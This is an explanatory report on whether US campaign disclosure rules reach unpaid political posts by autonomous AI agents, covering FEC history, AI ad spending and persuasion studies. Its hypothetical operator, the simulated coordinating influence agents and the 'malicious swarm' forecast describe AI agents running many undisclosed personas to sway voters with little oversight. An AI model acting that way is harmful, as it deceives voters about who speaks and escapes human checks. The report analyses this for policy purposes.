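# Do campaign disclosure laws cover political posts by autonomous AI agents?

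## What does campaign disclosure law require, and what triggers it?

Campaign disclosure laws require people who spend money on elections to identify themselves and, in many cases, to report what they spent. The main federal statute in the United States, the Federal Election Campaign Act of 1971 (FECA), covers elections for president, the Senate and the House of Representatives. Congress created a regulator, the Federal Election Commission (FEC), in 1974, after controversial fundraising in the presidential campaigns of the 1960s and the Watergate scandal (Garrett, 2025).

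Disclosure rules developed when people wrote campaign messages and somebody usually paid to print, mail or broadcast them. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan and carry out tasks without a person approving each step. It can write and post political messages for very little money. Whether disclosure law covers those posts depends on a few definitions, most of them decades older than the technology.

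### A notice for the voter, a filing for the regulator

A disclaimer is a notice on a political message that tells voters who paid for it and whether a candidate authorised it, as the FEC explained in *Independent Expenditures and Pre-Election Communications* (2020). A campaign's own notice can be as short as "Paid for by the Sam Jones for Congress Committee", one of the samples in the FEC's *Advertising and disclaimers*. If a union or a private citizen pays for an ad that no campaign approved, the notice must give the payer's full name, a contact detail (a permanent street address, telephone number or website) and a statement that no candidate authorised the message. On an online ad with text, readers must be able to see the notice without clicking on anything. If the notice would fill more than a quarter of the ad, the payer may shorten it to a statement of who paid and put the rest one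 click away.

A disclosure report is a filing that tells the regulator, and through it the public, what someone raised or spent over a period of time, rather than on a single message. Political committees must make what the FEC's *Internet communications and activity* (2006) calls "best efforts" to identify donors who give more than $200 in a year. For an individual donor, that means a name, mailing address, occupation and employer. Individuals and groups that are not committees use a separate form, described in the FEC's *Reporting independent expenditures on Form 5*, once their spending passes a low annual threshold. Reports also show what the money bought. The Dallas Express's *Chatbots, Deepfakes, And Super PACs* used federal and state filings to show that candidates and political groups were paying for AI tools, sometimes in quite small amounts, which the ads themselves could not have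 revealed.

Voters can see from the disclaimer whose message they are reading, while journalists and opponents can use the report to add up the money afterwards. A spender may have to provide one but not the other. A political committee must put a disclaimer on its public website however little the site cost. Someone who independently spends $1,000 on "vote for" bumper stickers must file a report but doesn't need a disclaimer, because the FEC exempts items too small to print one on conveniently.

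### The terms that decide who has to disclose

Suppose Marsh is running for the House and a retired teacher pays $400 for a newspaper ad that reads "Vote for Marsh". Under FECA, an expenditure is a payment or gift made to influence a federal election, so the $400 counts. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Federal Election Campaigns* (2023) notes that the definition covers "anything of value" as well as money, so a payment in goods would count too.

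The ad is express advocacy because it plainly calls for the election or defeat of a named candidate. The FEC's regulations define express advocacy in two ways, set out in *Scope and Definitions* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal rules. The first covers phrases such as "vote for", "defeat" and "re-elect your Congressman", along with slogans such as "Nixon's the One" that can reasonably be read only as urging a candidate's election or defeat. The second covers a message without such phrases if reasonable people, taking it as a whole, could not disagree that it urges a vote for or against someone. If the teacher's ad had said "Marsh voted to close the county hospital; call and complain", it would probably have been issue advocacy, which federal campaign finance law mostly does not regulate.

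If the teacher consulted nobody in Marsh's campaign or party, the ad is an independent expenditure, meaning spending on express advocacy that isn't coordinated with a candidate or party. If Marsh's campaign manager had suggested the ad, the spending would be coordinated. The $400 would then be an in-kind contribution, a gift to the campaign in a form other than cash, and would count against the limit on what the teacher may give.

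The FEC's *Coordinated communications* sets out a three-part test for coordination. Someone other than the campaign must pay for at least part of the message, the content must fall into one of five classes, such as express advocacy, and the payer and the campaign must have dealt with each other in one of several ways. The third part is met if the campaign requests or suggests the message, agrees to the payer's suggestion, has "material involvement" in decisions about the content, audience, medium, outlet or timing, or has a substantial discussion of its plans with the payer. It can also be met if a shared vendor or former staff member passes on inside information. The two sides need no formal agreement. A teacher who only reads Marsh's website and takes up its themes has not coordinated, because the rule (eCFR, *What is a "coordinated communication"?*) makes an exception for publicly available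 sources.

An in-kind contribution, which is a gift of goods or services, does not have to involve a political message. A landlord who rents a campaign a $1,000 office for $200 has contributed $800, because the FEC values the gift at the difference between the usual charge and the price paid. A major exception is an individual's unpaid work for a campaign, which does not count as a contribution, however skilled it is.

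Finally, suppose the teacher and three friends pool $3,000 and run the ad for a month. They may have become a political committee, such as a PAC, which has to register with the FEC and file regular reports. The regulation applies to a "group of persons" that raises or spends more than $1,000 in a calendar year for federal elections, and the Supreme Court in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) added that electing candidates must be the group's major purpose. One person acting alone is not a group, so the teacher could spend ten times as much without becoming a committee, but would still have to file reports.

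These distinctions still apply after the Supreme Court's ruling of 30 June 2026, which struck down FECA's limits on what parties may spend in coordination with their candidates. The teacher's contribution limit also remains in force. According to the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026), the Court counted disclosure among the safeguards that made the party spending limits unnecessary.

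### Six commissioners, four votes

The FEC interprets FECA, collects the reports and brings civil enforcement cases. The president appoints its six commissioners and the Senate confirms them; no more than three may belong to one party, and any official action takes at least four votes, according to the FEC's *Leadership and structure*. When three Democrats and three Republicans are in office, neither party can issue a rule, give a formal advisory opinion or pursue a violator without at least one vote from the other.

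Congress designed the FEC this way to keep either party from using the agency against its rivals. The design also leads to deadlock on contested questions, including AI. In June 2023 the commissioners split over whether to invite public comment on a petition about AI-generated ads. The FEC then lost its quorum in April 2025 and had not regained it when Greenwood (2026), in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*, reported on 7 December that the Senate was about to vote on two nominees.

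### Payment, sponsor, audience

Campaign disclosure duties depend on a payment, an identifiable sponsor, and in some cases the size of the audience or the number of messages.

Payment is the most important trigger, because without it there is no expenditure to report and no payer to name. Two kinds of payment matter under the law. Input costs are the costs of producing a post, such as staff, research and software. A placement fee is what someone pays to put the post in front of people. An AI agent's posts can involve one without the other. A campaign video, for example, can cost thousands of dollars to make and nothing to upload.

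The disclaimer rules apply mostly to "public communications", the FEC's category of regulated mass messages. Online content falls into that category only if someone paid to place or promote it on another person's website, device, app or advertising platform. Promoting a message here means paying the platform to increase its circulation, prominence or availability, which social media users call boosting. Rules that the FEC adopted in 2006, known as the internet exemption, leave unpaid online political activity largely unregulated. The coordination test also uses the public communication category, which covers four of its five classes of content; the fifth consists of certain broadcast ads. The definition of an independent expenditure does not mention public communications, so a message that needs no disclaimer may still have to be reported.

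The second trigger is a sponsor, the person or organisation the law holds to be behind the message. The disclaimer has to name someone, and someone has to file the report. FECA puts its duties on a "person", which the regulations define broadly to include individuals, partnerships, committees, associations, corporations, labour organisations and any other organisation or group of persons. Software is not on the list. The duties still fall on someone, because a person or company always set the software running, but somebody has to work out which one is responsible.

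Some rules depend on how many messages are sent or how many people can receive them. Sending more than 500 identical or substantially similar pieces of mail within 30 days is a "mass mailing", which counts as a public communication. The same threshold applies to telephone calls. Letters that differ only in the recipient's name, occupation or location still count as substantially similar. Political committees must put disclaimers on their emails once they send more than 500 substantially similar ones. A separate rule covers broadcast, cable and satellite ads that name a federal candidate shortly before an election, even if the ads contain no appeal for votes. For House and Senate races, it applies only if at least 50,000 people in the candidate's district or state can receive the ad.

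### What the rules contain on AI

Federal law has no campaign rule written for AI agents. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Campaign Finance Policy* (2024) found no federal statute or regulation that specifically addresses AI in campaigns. It also concluded that existing disclaimer requirements appear to apply to AI-made ads as they do to others. For example, an AI-made television ad needs the same "paid for by" line as any other television ad. The requirements don't oblige the sponsor to disclose that AI made the ad, and campaigns are generally free to choose what technology they use.

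In September 2024, the FEC declined to write new rules when it closed a petition from the advocacy group Public Citizen. It confirmed that FECA's ban on fraudulent misrepresentation, which forbids people from falsely presenting themselves as speaking for a candidate or party, applies whatever technology they use. Discussion at the meeting suggested that most commissioners thought they lacked the authority to do more.

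Legislators have done more, mainly on deepfakes, which are realistic AI-generated images, video and audio of real people. By June 2026, more than 30 states had passed laws on their use in political messages, but there was still no federal law, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), a law-firm alert. The U.S. Congress' *AI Ads Act* (2026), a Senate bill introduced the following month, would amend the misrepresentation ban to cover AI. These measures concern what a message depicts or whom it impersonates. A truthful post from an invented username that urges people to vote for a real candidate raises neither problem.

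An agent differs from the AI tools that campaign workers already use. A staff member who asks a chatbot for five versions of a fundraising email still picks one, edits it, chooses the mailing list and sends it. An agent's operator, the person or organisation that starts it and gives it its goal, may do none of that, and can pay for thousands of messages without reading one. The agent chooses the wording, timing and targets, and can change them in response to replies. These are much the same decisions that the FEC lists under material involvement when it looks for coordination. In an ordinary campaign, people would readily describe whoever made them as the author of the message.

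### A standing example

In a hypothetical case, one person with no ties to any campaign or party pays $60 a month for access to an AI model and for a set of social media accounts. This operator tells an agent to help a named candidate for the US Senate and gives it no further instructions. The agent runs 40 accounts and posts 2,000 messages a day, each urging a vote for the candidate. Nobody pays to boost the messages.

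That comes to 50 posts a day per account and about 60,000 a month in total, at a tenth of a cent each. The operator approves none of the posts before they appear, and the candidate's campaign has had no contact with the operator or the agent.

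## What can AI agents do in politics now, and what does it cost?

This report's example of an agent campaigning unsupervised for a Senate candidate is hypothetical but plausible. AI agents have already run small advertising agencies, from choosing the message to studying the results, though the evidence comes from a newsletter's modest ad budget. Groups of agents have also promoted a candidate together without step-by-step instructions, but on a simulated social network, not in a real race.

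### AI-made ads in the 2026 midterms

The Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) listed at least 164 political ads that AI tools had generated or enhanced by early September. By mid-October the project had counted 220, according to Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026). Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026), published shortly after the election, reported a total more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure. The multiple is that large mostly because the 2024 figure was only about $60,000. Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the ads. Ad spending of all kinds had passed $7 billion by late October, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026), so AI-made ads accounted for less than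 3% of the total.

Most AI-made political ads raise no new problem for disclosure law, because somebody paid to promote them and the disclaimer rules cover paid promotion. People also stayed in charge of the ads. In one online ad, viewed millions of times, the Texas Senate candidate James Talarico appears to wear a dress and sing a parody of "My Favorite Things". *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026) reports that AI produced the footage but a conservative nonprofit, Citizens for Sanity, published it. Federal law doesn't require a notice that AI was involved. More than 70% of AI campaign videos had none, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026).

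An agent that posted without buying promotion would not appear in these spending totals. Other research gives some idea of what the totals miss. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI to hold text conversations with voters, and research showing that a growing share of social media posts are written by AI. Counting AI-written posts doesn't show how many came from agents and how many from people pasting in text from a chatbot.

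### Four ad agencies run by AI

Consultants and creative agencies still made most of the decisions behind the midterm ads, as Bohrnsen (2026) pointed out in *Building a fully automated political ads agency*. Free Systems, Bohrnsen's newsletter on AI and politics, tried handing those decisions to software. It set up four AI agencies using models from different developers and gave each $100 a week for Instagram ads to attract subscribers to the newsletter.

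Each agency divided the work among several roles. An agent called the boss read the newsletter's archive of about 40 posts, split the budget and told designers what to draft. An art director checked each draft against the original article before an artist made the picture. A critic then judged the finished ad and asked for changes. After the ads ran, an analyst studied the results and the cycle began again.

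Over four weeks the agencies produced 79 ads, which drew more than 27,000 views and over 100 subscribers. By the end they were gaining nearly three times as many subscribers a week as at the start, and each one cost less than half as much. Bohrnsen's team dropped one agency after two weeks for poor results. Meta, which owns Instagram, barred eight of the ads for breaking its policies.

Each ad cost 14 cents to make, so all 79 cost about $11. The weekly budgets came to roughly $1,400, allowing for the agency that left early. If the agencies spent it all, more than 99% of the money went to placing the ads. The agencies improved quickly, but they still paid up to $14 on average for a subscriber the brief had valued at about $1.

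The ads promoted research rather than candidates, so they weren't express advocacy, and the experiment didn't test the agents on an election message. If the ads had urged a vote for someone, the placement fees would have brought them under the disclaimer rules. The standing example has no placement fees, which make up nearly all the spending that would make the operation visible.

### Agents that organise themselves

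Bohrnsen's agents had assigned jobs. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents would start working together without assigned jobs. The researchers, most of them at the University of Southern California, built a simulated version of X with 50 AI-run accounts. Ten were influence agents told to promote a candidate and spread a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter users from the 2020 election. Half of these 40 accounts shared the campaign's politics, and the other half opposed them.

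The researchers ran the simulation under three conditions, three times each:

- **Common goal.** The influence agents knew what they had to achieve but not who else was on the team.
- **Teammate awareness.** They also knew which accounts belonged to their teammates.
- **Collective decision-making.** Every five rounds they reviewed their results and each proposed three ideas, which a separate agent turned into a shared plan.

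When the agents knew only the goal, 82% of their re-shares went to one another's posts. That share rose to 96% when they also knew who their teammates were, and was 94% when they planned together as well. Their posts were much more alike than those of the ordinary users, and became slightly more alike at each of these steps. Most of the gain in teamwork came from telling the agents who their teammates were, without meetings or instructions to cooperate. The agents that planned together settled on tactics seen in real influence campaigns, such as boosting posts that had already done well and repeating the same key phrases.

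The effect on the audience, which was also software, was smaller. Ordinary users re-shared each influence post 0.75 times on average in the first condition and 1.19 times in the third, but they commented no more often, and the audience became no more varied. All 50 accounts ran on one model, and three runs per condition is too few to detect small differences. The simulation is good evidence that agents can organise a campaign among themselves, but weak evidence of how people would respond.

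Coordination among one operator's agents is not coordination under FECA, because the law's definition requires coordinating with a candidate or party. The Washington Times (2026) noted in its report on the study that a person still has to set the goal and assemble the team. The agents can then work out a strategy that the operator never chose and may never see.

### What 1,000 posts cost

Wages and writing speeds from the persuasion experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues give a rough cost for human-written messages. Expert debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word message, so 1,000 messages would take about 26 hours. The lowest-paid participants earned £12 an hour and professional canvassers £140. At $1.30 to the pound, 1,000 messages would cost between $410 and $4,800. This is a low estimate because it leaves out time spent on research, approval and other tasks.

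Reports in 2024 put political influencers' fees at $5,000 to $15,000 a post. The best measured figure for an agent is Bohrnsen's 14 cents for a finished picture ad, including the critic's revisions. A short text post should cost less, as assumed in the standing example.

| Who produces the posts | One post | 1,000 posts | What the price covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid staff | $0.41 to $4.80 | $410 to $4,800 | Writing time only |
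| Paid influencers | $5,000 to $15,000 | $5 million to $15 million | The post and the influencer's audience |
| Agents making picture ads | $0.14 | $140 | Production, without placement |
| Agent in the standing example | $0.001 | $1 | Model access and accounts |

Agents making picture ads cost only about two-thirds less than the cheapest staff. The savings are larger for text and increase with volume. People would need 53 hours to type the 2,000 posts a day in the running example, a day's work for about seven full-time writers. A campaign that hired those writers would have wages to report, and seven people would know about the operation.

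The influencer's price is much higher than the others because it buys an audience, whereas a new account starts with no followers. Agents have made posts very cheap to produce, but they haven't made it very cheap to get people to see them. Bohrnsen's agencies paid about 5 cents a view, including placement. An influencer who charged $10,000 would match that rate if 200,000 people saw the post.

### Would the posts change anyone's mind?

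Disclosure duties don't depend on whether a message persuades anyone. Persuasiveness matters more to lawmakers, who have to decide whether a gap in the rules is worth closing.

The closest evidence on how an agent's posts might affect readers comes from *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025). In three experiments with 4,829 participants, people who read AI-written messages changed their views on a range of policies, including contested ones such as a carbon tax and an assault weapons ban.

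Conversation may be more persuasive than a written message. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Science, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 AI models. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, and a conversation with GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. That works out to a shift in opinion of about 7 points on a 100-point scale for the message alone and about 10 for the conversation. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of the GPT-4o conversations remained.

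The models were most persuasive when the researchers told them to supply facts and evidence. Tailoring the argument to the individual never added more than a point, so an operator would gain little from buying data on voters. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The researchers also trained a small, freely available model to be about as persuasive as GPT-4o. Many models of that size can run on a laptop, so an operator might not have to pay an AI company.

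In the American experiments reported in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), neither personalised nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. This agrees with the British results on tailoring but not on conversation. If the American findings are right, an agent that only publishes posts loses less persuasive power by not holding conversations than the British results imply.

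The companion paper in Nature tested whether chatbots could change people's views of candidates rather than issues. David Rand and colleagues recruited 2,306 US citizens before the 2024 presidential election and assigned each to a chatbot that argued for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. The chatbots slightly strengthened the views of people who already favoured the chatbot's candidate and had a larger effect on those who didn't. Experiments during the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland gave similar results, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a summary from the journal's publisher. Petrova (2025) reported in *AI can change political opinions* that the chatbots were often more persuasive than television ads. But the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them and had agreed to listen.

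In 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with skilled human persuaders across 18,978 conversations. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. Its advantage seems to come from volume. The AI wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, and when the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters they had coached. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

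### The swarm forecast and its sceptics

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) predict that one person who combined these abilities at scale could run thousands of personas and create the impression that a view has wide support. Science published their paper, *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, in January 2026. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with lasting identities and memories that pursue shared goals while varying what they write. The agents adapt to reactions, need little human oversight and can work across several platforms.

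This is a forecast. Schroeder and colleagues call their routes to harm "conditional claims" that platform design and people's growing distrust of unverified content could weaken. They also note that when Russia's Internet Research Agency ran a human-operated campaign on Twitter in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of the material, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They think AI could remove the limits of cost and speed that held such operations back. It is less clear whether AI would also widen their audience.

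In *Don't Panic (Yet)* (July 2025), Felix Simon and Sacha Altay doubt that AI changes much. They argue that mass persuasion is hard because most voters have settled loyalties and limited time for politics, and cheaper messages don't change that. They also argue that commentators overestimated AI's effect on the 2024 elections.

Later experiments have answered part of this. Rand told Scientific American that the Nature and Science results are evidence against the view that people's political opinions are extremely hard to change. That seems right for someone who spends ten minutes in a text conversation with a capable model. The 2026 follow-up found that a small part of the effect can last for months.

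The argument about reach still stands, and Hackenburg and colleagues largely accept it. They note that how many people see a message can matter more than how persuasive it is, and that few people outside a paid study would debate a chatbot for 14 minutes, the typical length in their experiments. Bohrnsen's agencies had to pay to get views. The laboratory results don't contradict the sceptics' reading of 2024 either, since they measure how AI can affect willing participants, not how it affected an electorate.

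Less than two weeks before the midterms, Dale Leal (2026) reported in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that the ads' effect on the election was still unknown. Those were paid ads with spending records, and the effect of unpaid posts by agents would be even harder to measure.

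## Must an unpaid post by an AI agent say who is behind it?

Federal law usually doesn't require an unpaid post by an AI agent to say who is behind it. Online posts need a disclaimer only if someone paid to place or promote them, though political committees have a few extra duties. An agent can publish thousands of posts without anyone making such a payment. If the operator pays the platform to promote a post, that post needs a disclaimer, but it is harder to say whether the same is true when the operator pays for a subscription that makes all of an account's posts more visible.

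### How the rule works

Two regulations decide whether a message needs a disclaimer. The eCFR's *§ 110.11 Communications; advertising; disclaimers* lists the messages that need one, and most of the list depends on the definition of a public communication in the eCFR's *§ 100.26 Public communication*. For an online post, the analysis runs in this order:

1. **Payment.** Did someone pay to place or promote the post on another person's website or platform? If not, the post isn't a public communication, and for most people the analysis ends here.
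2. **Speaker and content.** A political committee must put a disclaimer on every public communication. Anyone else needs one only for express advocacy or a request for contributions.
3. **Exceptions.** The rule excuses some items on which a notice would be inconvenient or impracticable.

The first question is whether anyone paid to place or promote the post. If nobody did, its wording doesn't affect whether it must say who is behind it, even if it includes "Vote for Marsh," which is express advocacy wherever it appears.

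The duty to include a disclaimer falls on whoever pays to place an online ad, even if someone else created, produced or distributed it. An operator who buys an ad therefore has the same duty when software wrote it.

### How payment became the test

In 1995 the FEC applied its disclaimer rules to many online ads, according to *FEC Updates Online Ad Disclaimer Rules* (2023), a comment in the Harvard Law Review. The Bipartisan Campaign Reform Act of 2002 then defined public communications by listing media such as television, newspapers, billboards and mass mailings, followed by "any other form of general public political advertising". The list didn't mention the internet, and the FEC reversed itself and excluded all online content. In 2004 a federal district court rejected this blanket exclusion in *Shays v. FEC*. The court held that some online messages clearly were political advertising and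 left the FEC to determine which.

In 2006, the FEC decided that the only online content that counted was ads someone had paid to place on another person's website. It had received more than 800 public comments, most of them asking for little or no regulation. Since 2002, anyone who sent more than 500 similar unsolicited emails urging a vote for a candidate had needed to include a disclaimer. The 2006 rule limited that requirement to political committees. The commissioners had come to think that the old test put too much weight on the number of emails and too little on whether anyone had spent money. That choice matters more now because an AI agent's operator sends a great many messages and spends very little.

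The word "website" soon became too narrow. If Senator Bernie Sanders ran an ad on Facebook's website, it needed a disclaimer, but the same ad in Facebook's phone app arguably did not. The FEC began work on a new rule in 2011 and deadlocked shortly before the 2018 midterms. In November 2022 it was ready to vote on a draft covering ads "placed or promoted" for a fee. Commissioner Sean Cooksey, a Republican, called the draft burdensome and confusing, and libertarian groups objected that it would extend to political speech. The FEC cancelled the vote, released a narrower draft and passed it 5–0 three days later. Ellen Weintraub, a Democrat who had championed the broader version, abstained.

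*Commission adopts final rule on internet communications disclaimers* (FEC, 2022) dates the new rule to 1 December, and the rule took effect in March 2023. It covered apps, devices and advertising platforms as well as websites, but left out the word "promoted". According to the Harvard comment, an advertiser might exploit the omission by paying Facebook to show a post to more people or by paying an influencer to share it.

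A year later the FEC dealt with the first. A campaign could have posted a video for free, paid the platform to spread it, and argued that it had paid nothing to *place* it. Under the FEC's December 2023 amendment, a post also counts if someone pays the platform "in order to increase the circulation, prominence, or availability of the communication". The change took effect on 1 March 2024, according to the FEC's *Commission updates regulations to address technological advances* (2024).

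Opponents of the amendment that brought boosted posts under the FEC's disclaimer rule worried that the phrase "promoted for a fee" would cover the staff and technology used to make a post. The FEC (2024) replied that the phrase doesn't apply if the speaker's only costs are for creating the message or for publishing it in a forum the speaker controls. An operator's subscription to an AI model is the same kind of cost as the payrolls and design work the opponents had in mind, so paying for an agent to write a post doesn't count as promoting it for a fee.

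### Why the FEC left unpaid speech alone

Much of the explanation that the FEC (2006) published with its rule concerned cost. Reaching the public through television or radio took substantial fees, while anyone could start a blog for free or use a computer in a public library. Posting a political opinion often took only the author's time and energy, and the commissioners compared it to speaking from a soapbox in a public square. They wanted individuals and small groups to campaign on an equal footing with corporations, unions and PACs without first raising large sums.

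The FEC reasoned that in every medium Congress listed, a speaker normally has to pay the facility's owner each time he or she wants to reach the public, but a person with a website doesn't. It grouped a $5,000-a-week header ad on the Chicago Tribune's site with newspaper and television ads because the buyer had to pay the site's owner for access to an established audience. Because Congress had not listed the internet, online content could qualify only as "advertising", which the FEC took to mean paid messages.

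The commissioners also saw little harm to prevent. People had to seek out a website, whereas a television ad reaches anyone watching. The FEC had no record of online activity that posed a significant danger of corruption. Individuals, unlike corporations, seldom had lawyers to interpret the rules or answer a complaint from a political opponent, and several commenters warned that the rules would lead some people to stop posting.

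The case against requiring disclaimers on unpaid posts was strong. The rule would have put legal duties on the speakers least able to handle them, when there was little spending to reveal.

### Which reasons survive an operator with 40 accounts?

Posting is still cheap and open to almost anyone, and agents have made it cheaper. But in 2006 a person had to write the posts, which limited how much one person could say. One blogger told the FEC that his site had more than 50,000 registered users and published about 200,000 words a day, of which he wrote about 2,000. An agent could now write all 200,000 words a day under thousands of invented names, and a visitor might not notice.

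That complicates the argument about equal footing. Anyone with $60 a month can run an agent like the one in the standing example, so access is still fairly equal. But readers see what look like 40 supporters when there is only one. The commissioners were protecting people who wanted to speak for themselves, and their explanation did not cover one person posting as many.

The point about gatekeepers holds for payment, since nobody charges the operator for an ordinary post. It fits social media less well than personal websites, because someone else owns the platform and its ranking software largely determines who sees what. The idea that readers seek out what they see has held up least well, because feeds show people posts from accounts they never chose to follow, and an agent can reply directly to strangers.

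The argument that there is no corruption to prevent is still fair when the operator has never dealt with the candidate. But the Harvard comment lists informing voters as a separate purpose of disclosure, and a voter may want to know that 40 accounts belong to one person even if no politician owes that person anything. The concern about burdening individuals also remains just as strong. A disclosure duty triggered by using AI would apply to a pensioner who asks a chatbot to fix the spelling in a post.

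The argument from the statute is the hardest to overcome because it doesn't depend on technology. Its weakness is the meaning of "advertising". One dictionary that the FEC cited defined the word as calling public attention to something, "esp. by paid announcements", which makes payment typical rather than essential. The FEC had a stronger point, that all the media on Congress's list normally involve a charge. It also reasoned that Congress had defined public communications by medium and not by speaker, so the same post couldn't count when a party made it and not count when an individual did. By that logic, the FEC couldn't cover an agent's unpaid posts without also covering identical posts that people typed themselves, though Congress could.

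### The closest precedent: paid influencers

The FEC has not had to rule on an AI agent in any of these rulemakings, but in December 2023 it decided how to treat people paid to post. If a PAC posts a fundraising video on social media for free and then pays an influencer to share it, the FEC considers neither post a public communication. The same is true if the PAC pays the influencer to make and post something new. A disclaimer is required only if someone also pays the platform to spread the post.

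The FEC reasoned that influencers decide what to share with their own audiences, and that followers seek out their posts. In *FEC signals it will not regulate political social media influencers*, Cooksey told Axios that the decision was a win for free speech because it confined disclaimers to traditional paid ads. The FEC took a similar view of bloggers in 2006, when it declined to make them disclose payments from campaigns, partly because the campaigns already had to report those payments.

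The Campaign Legal Center (2023), which favours stronger disclosure, urged the FEC to add "promoted for a fee" to the rule, arguing that political advertisers could hardly ignore influencers. The FEC added the words but defined them in a way that excluded influencers.

All six commissioners voted for the rule, but Weintraub and her fellow Democrat Shana Broussard objected to this part of it. *How to Close the Federal Election Commission's Dark Money Loophole* (Weber, 2026) quotes their comparison with toothpaste endorsements. Rules enforced by the Federal Trade Commission require influencers to tell their followers when a brand pays for an endorsement, and the two commissioners thought influencers should have a similar duty when paid to promote a candidate. They also argued that disclosure would not stop influencers from talking to their fans or campaigns from hiring them.

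The dissenters are more persuasive in arguing that a paid endorsement is advertising, and the FEC's own explanation from 2006 supports them. The Commission said then that the distinguishing feature of advertising is paying to reach an established audience in a forum someone else controls. A PAC does this when it hires an influencer. A political ad in a newspaper needs a disclaimer even though readers choose the paper, so followers' choice to follow an influencer shouldn't exempt a paid endorsement.

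The Chorus Creator Incubator Program shows what the rule permits. Citing a 2025 WIRED investigation, Weber reports that Chorus, a group aligned with the Democrats, offered influencers $8,000 a month to promote candidates and issues, under contracts that barred them from revealing the arrangement. Weber describes the programme as entirely legal. A pro-Trump network called the Dilley Meme Team posted large amounts of AI-generated content during the 2024 campaign and received gifts and press credentials from the Trump campaign. Weber points out that cash payments might not have required disclosure either, because members posted to their own accounts.

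If paying $8,000 a month to the person who posts doesn't trigger a disclaimer, paying $60 a month for an AI model and some accounts probably doesn't either. But the FEC's reasons fit an agent less well than an influencer, because no individual chooses each of the agent's posts, and 40 newly created accounts have few followers who sought them out. That difference would be worth raising if the FEC took up advocates' petition against the influencer decision.

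The regulation could possibly be read to cover posts even when no one pays the platform to carry them. It defines "promoted for a fee" as a payment to the platform, but it doesn't define "placed for a fee". A PAC that hires a firm to run agents on social media has, in ordinary English, paid a fee to have messages placed on another person's website. But the explanation published with the 2023 rule firmly contradicts this reading, since it limits the definition to payments to the platform. Anyone arguing for the broader reading would have to persuade commissioners or a court that the text overrides the explanation.

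### Stricter duties for committees, and a few excuses

Political committees must put disclaimers on their public websites and bulk emails even when they pay no fee to publish them. The FEC reasoned that Congress required disclaimers from committees whatever their messages contain, but from everyone else only for certain content. It also found that committees generally complied with the email rule and that adding a notice was little trouble. So if a PAC puts a campaigning chatbot on its own website, the site must identify the PAC, while an individual who builds the same site doesn't have to include a disclaimer.

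The 2023 rule extended the disclaimer requirement for committees' websites to their "internet applications". It isn't clear whether these include a committee's account on a platform such as Instagram. The FEC described applications as newer technology that does the job of websites, such as phone apps, smart TVs and gaming dashboards. That sounds more like a committee's own app than its page on another company's platform. The FEC also gave the example of a committee that posts a video for free and then pays the platform to boost it, which makes the video a public communication. This implies that the video wouldn't be one without the boost. A PAC whose agent posts only on social media can therefore reasonably argue that the posts need no disclaimer, but the rule's text doesn't settle the question.

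Some paid messages are also exempt from the rule. The exemptions cover bumper stickers and other small items, as well as skywriting, water towers, clothing and other displays on which a notice would be impracticable. Before 2022, the FEC often deadlocked over how its rules applied to online ads, and companies such as Facebook avoided complying. The exemptions still exist, but the shortened disclaimer introduced in 2022 leaves little reason to use them online. An operator who pays to boost a text post would struggle to show that a name and a link would not fit.

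### Three versions of the standing example

The posts in the original example need no disclaimer because nobody pays to promote them. They are express advocacy, but they aren't public communications, and the operator is an individual, not a political committee. The number of posts doesn't change this, and neither does the cost of the model, which is a cost of creating the messages. In its 2006 guidance on personal email, the FEC stated the general position that individuals may send unlimited political messages without identifying themselves. Whether the operator must report any spending depends on other rules, including an exemption for individuals' own internet activity.

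If the operator pays the platform $20 to boost one of the posts, that post needs a disclaimer naming the operator. No minimum amount applies. In 2006 commenters asked the FEC to exempt cheap ads, some of which then cost as little as $10 a week, but it refused because Congress had set no threshold. The FEC added that it might use its discretion in enforcement when the amount was insubstantial, so an operator who left the disclaimer off would break the rule but might not be penalised.

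The disclosure duty applies only to the boosted post. At 2,000 posts a day, the operator would have to put a name on one of about 60,000 posts that month. Someone who saw only the other 39 accounts would not see that name.

In the third version, the operator doesn't boost any posts but buys each account a monthly subscription, and the platform ranks subscribers' posts higher. The eCFR's wording gives some support to requiring a disclaimer on every post, because the operator pays the platform and the definition includes greater prominence. The text doesn't require a separate payment for each post.

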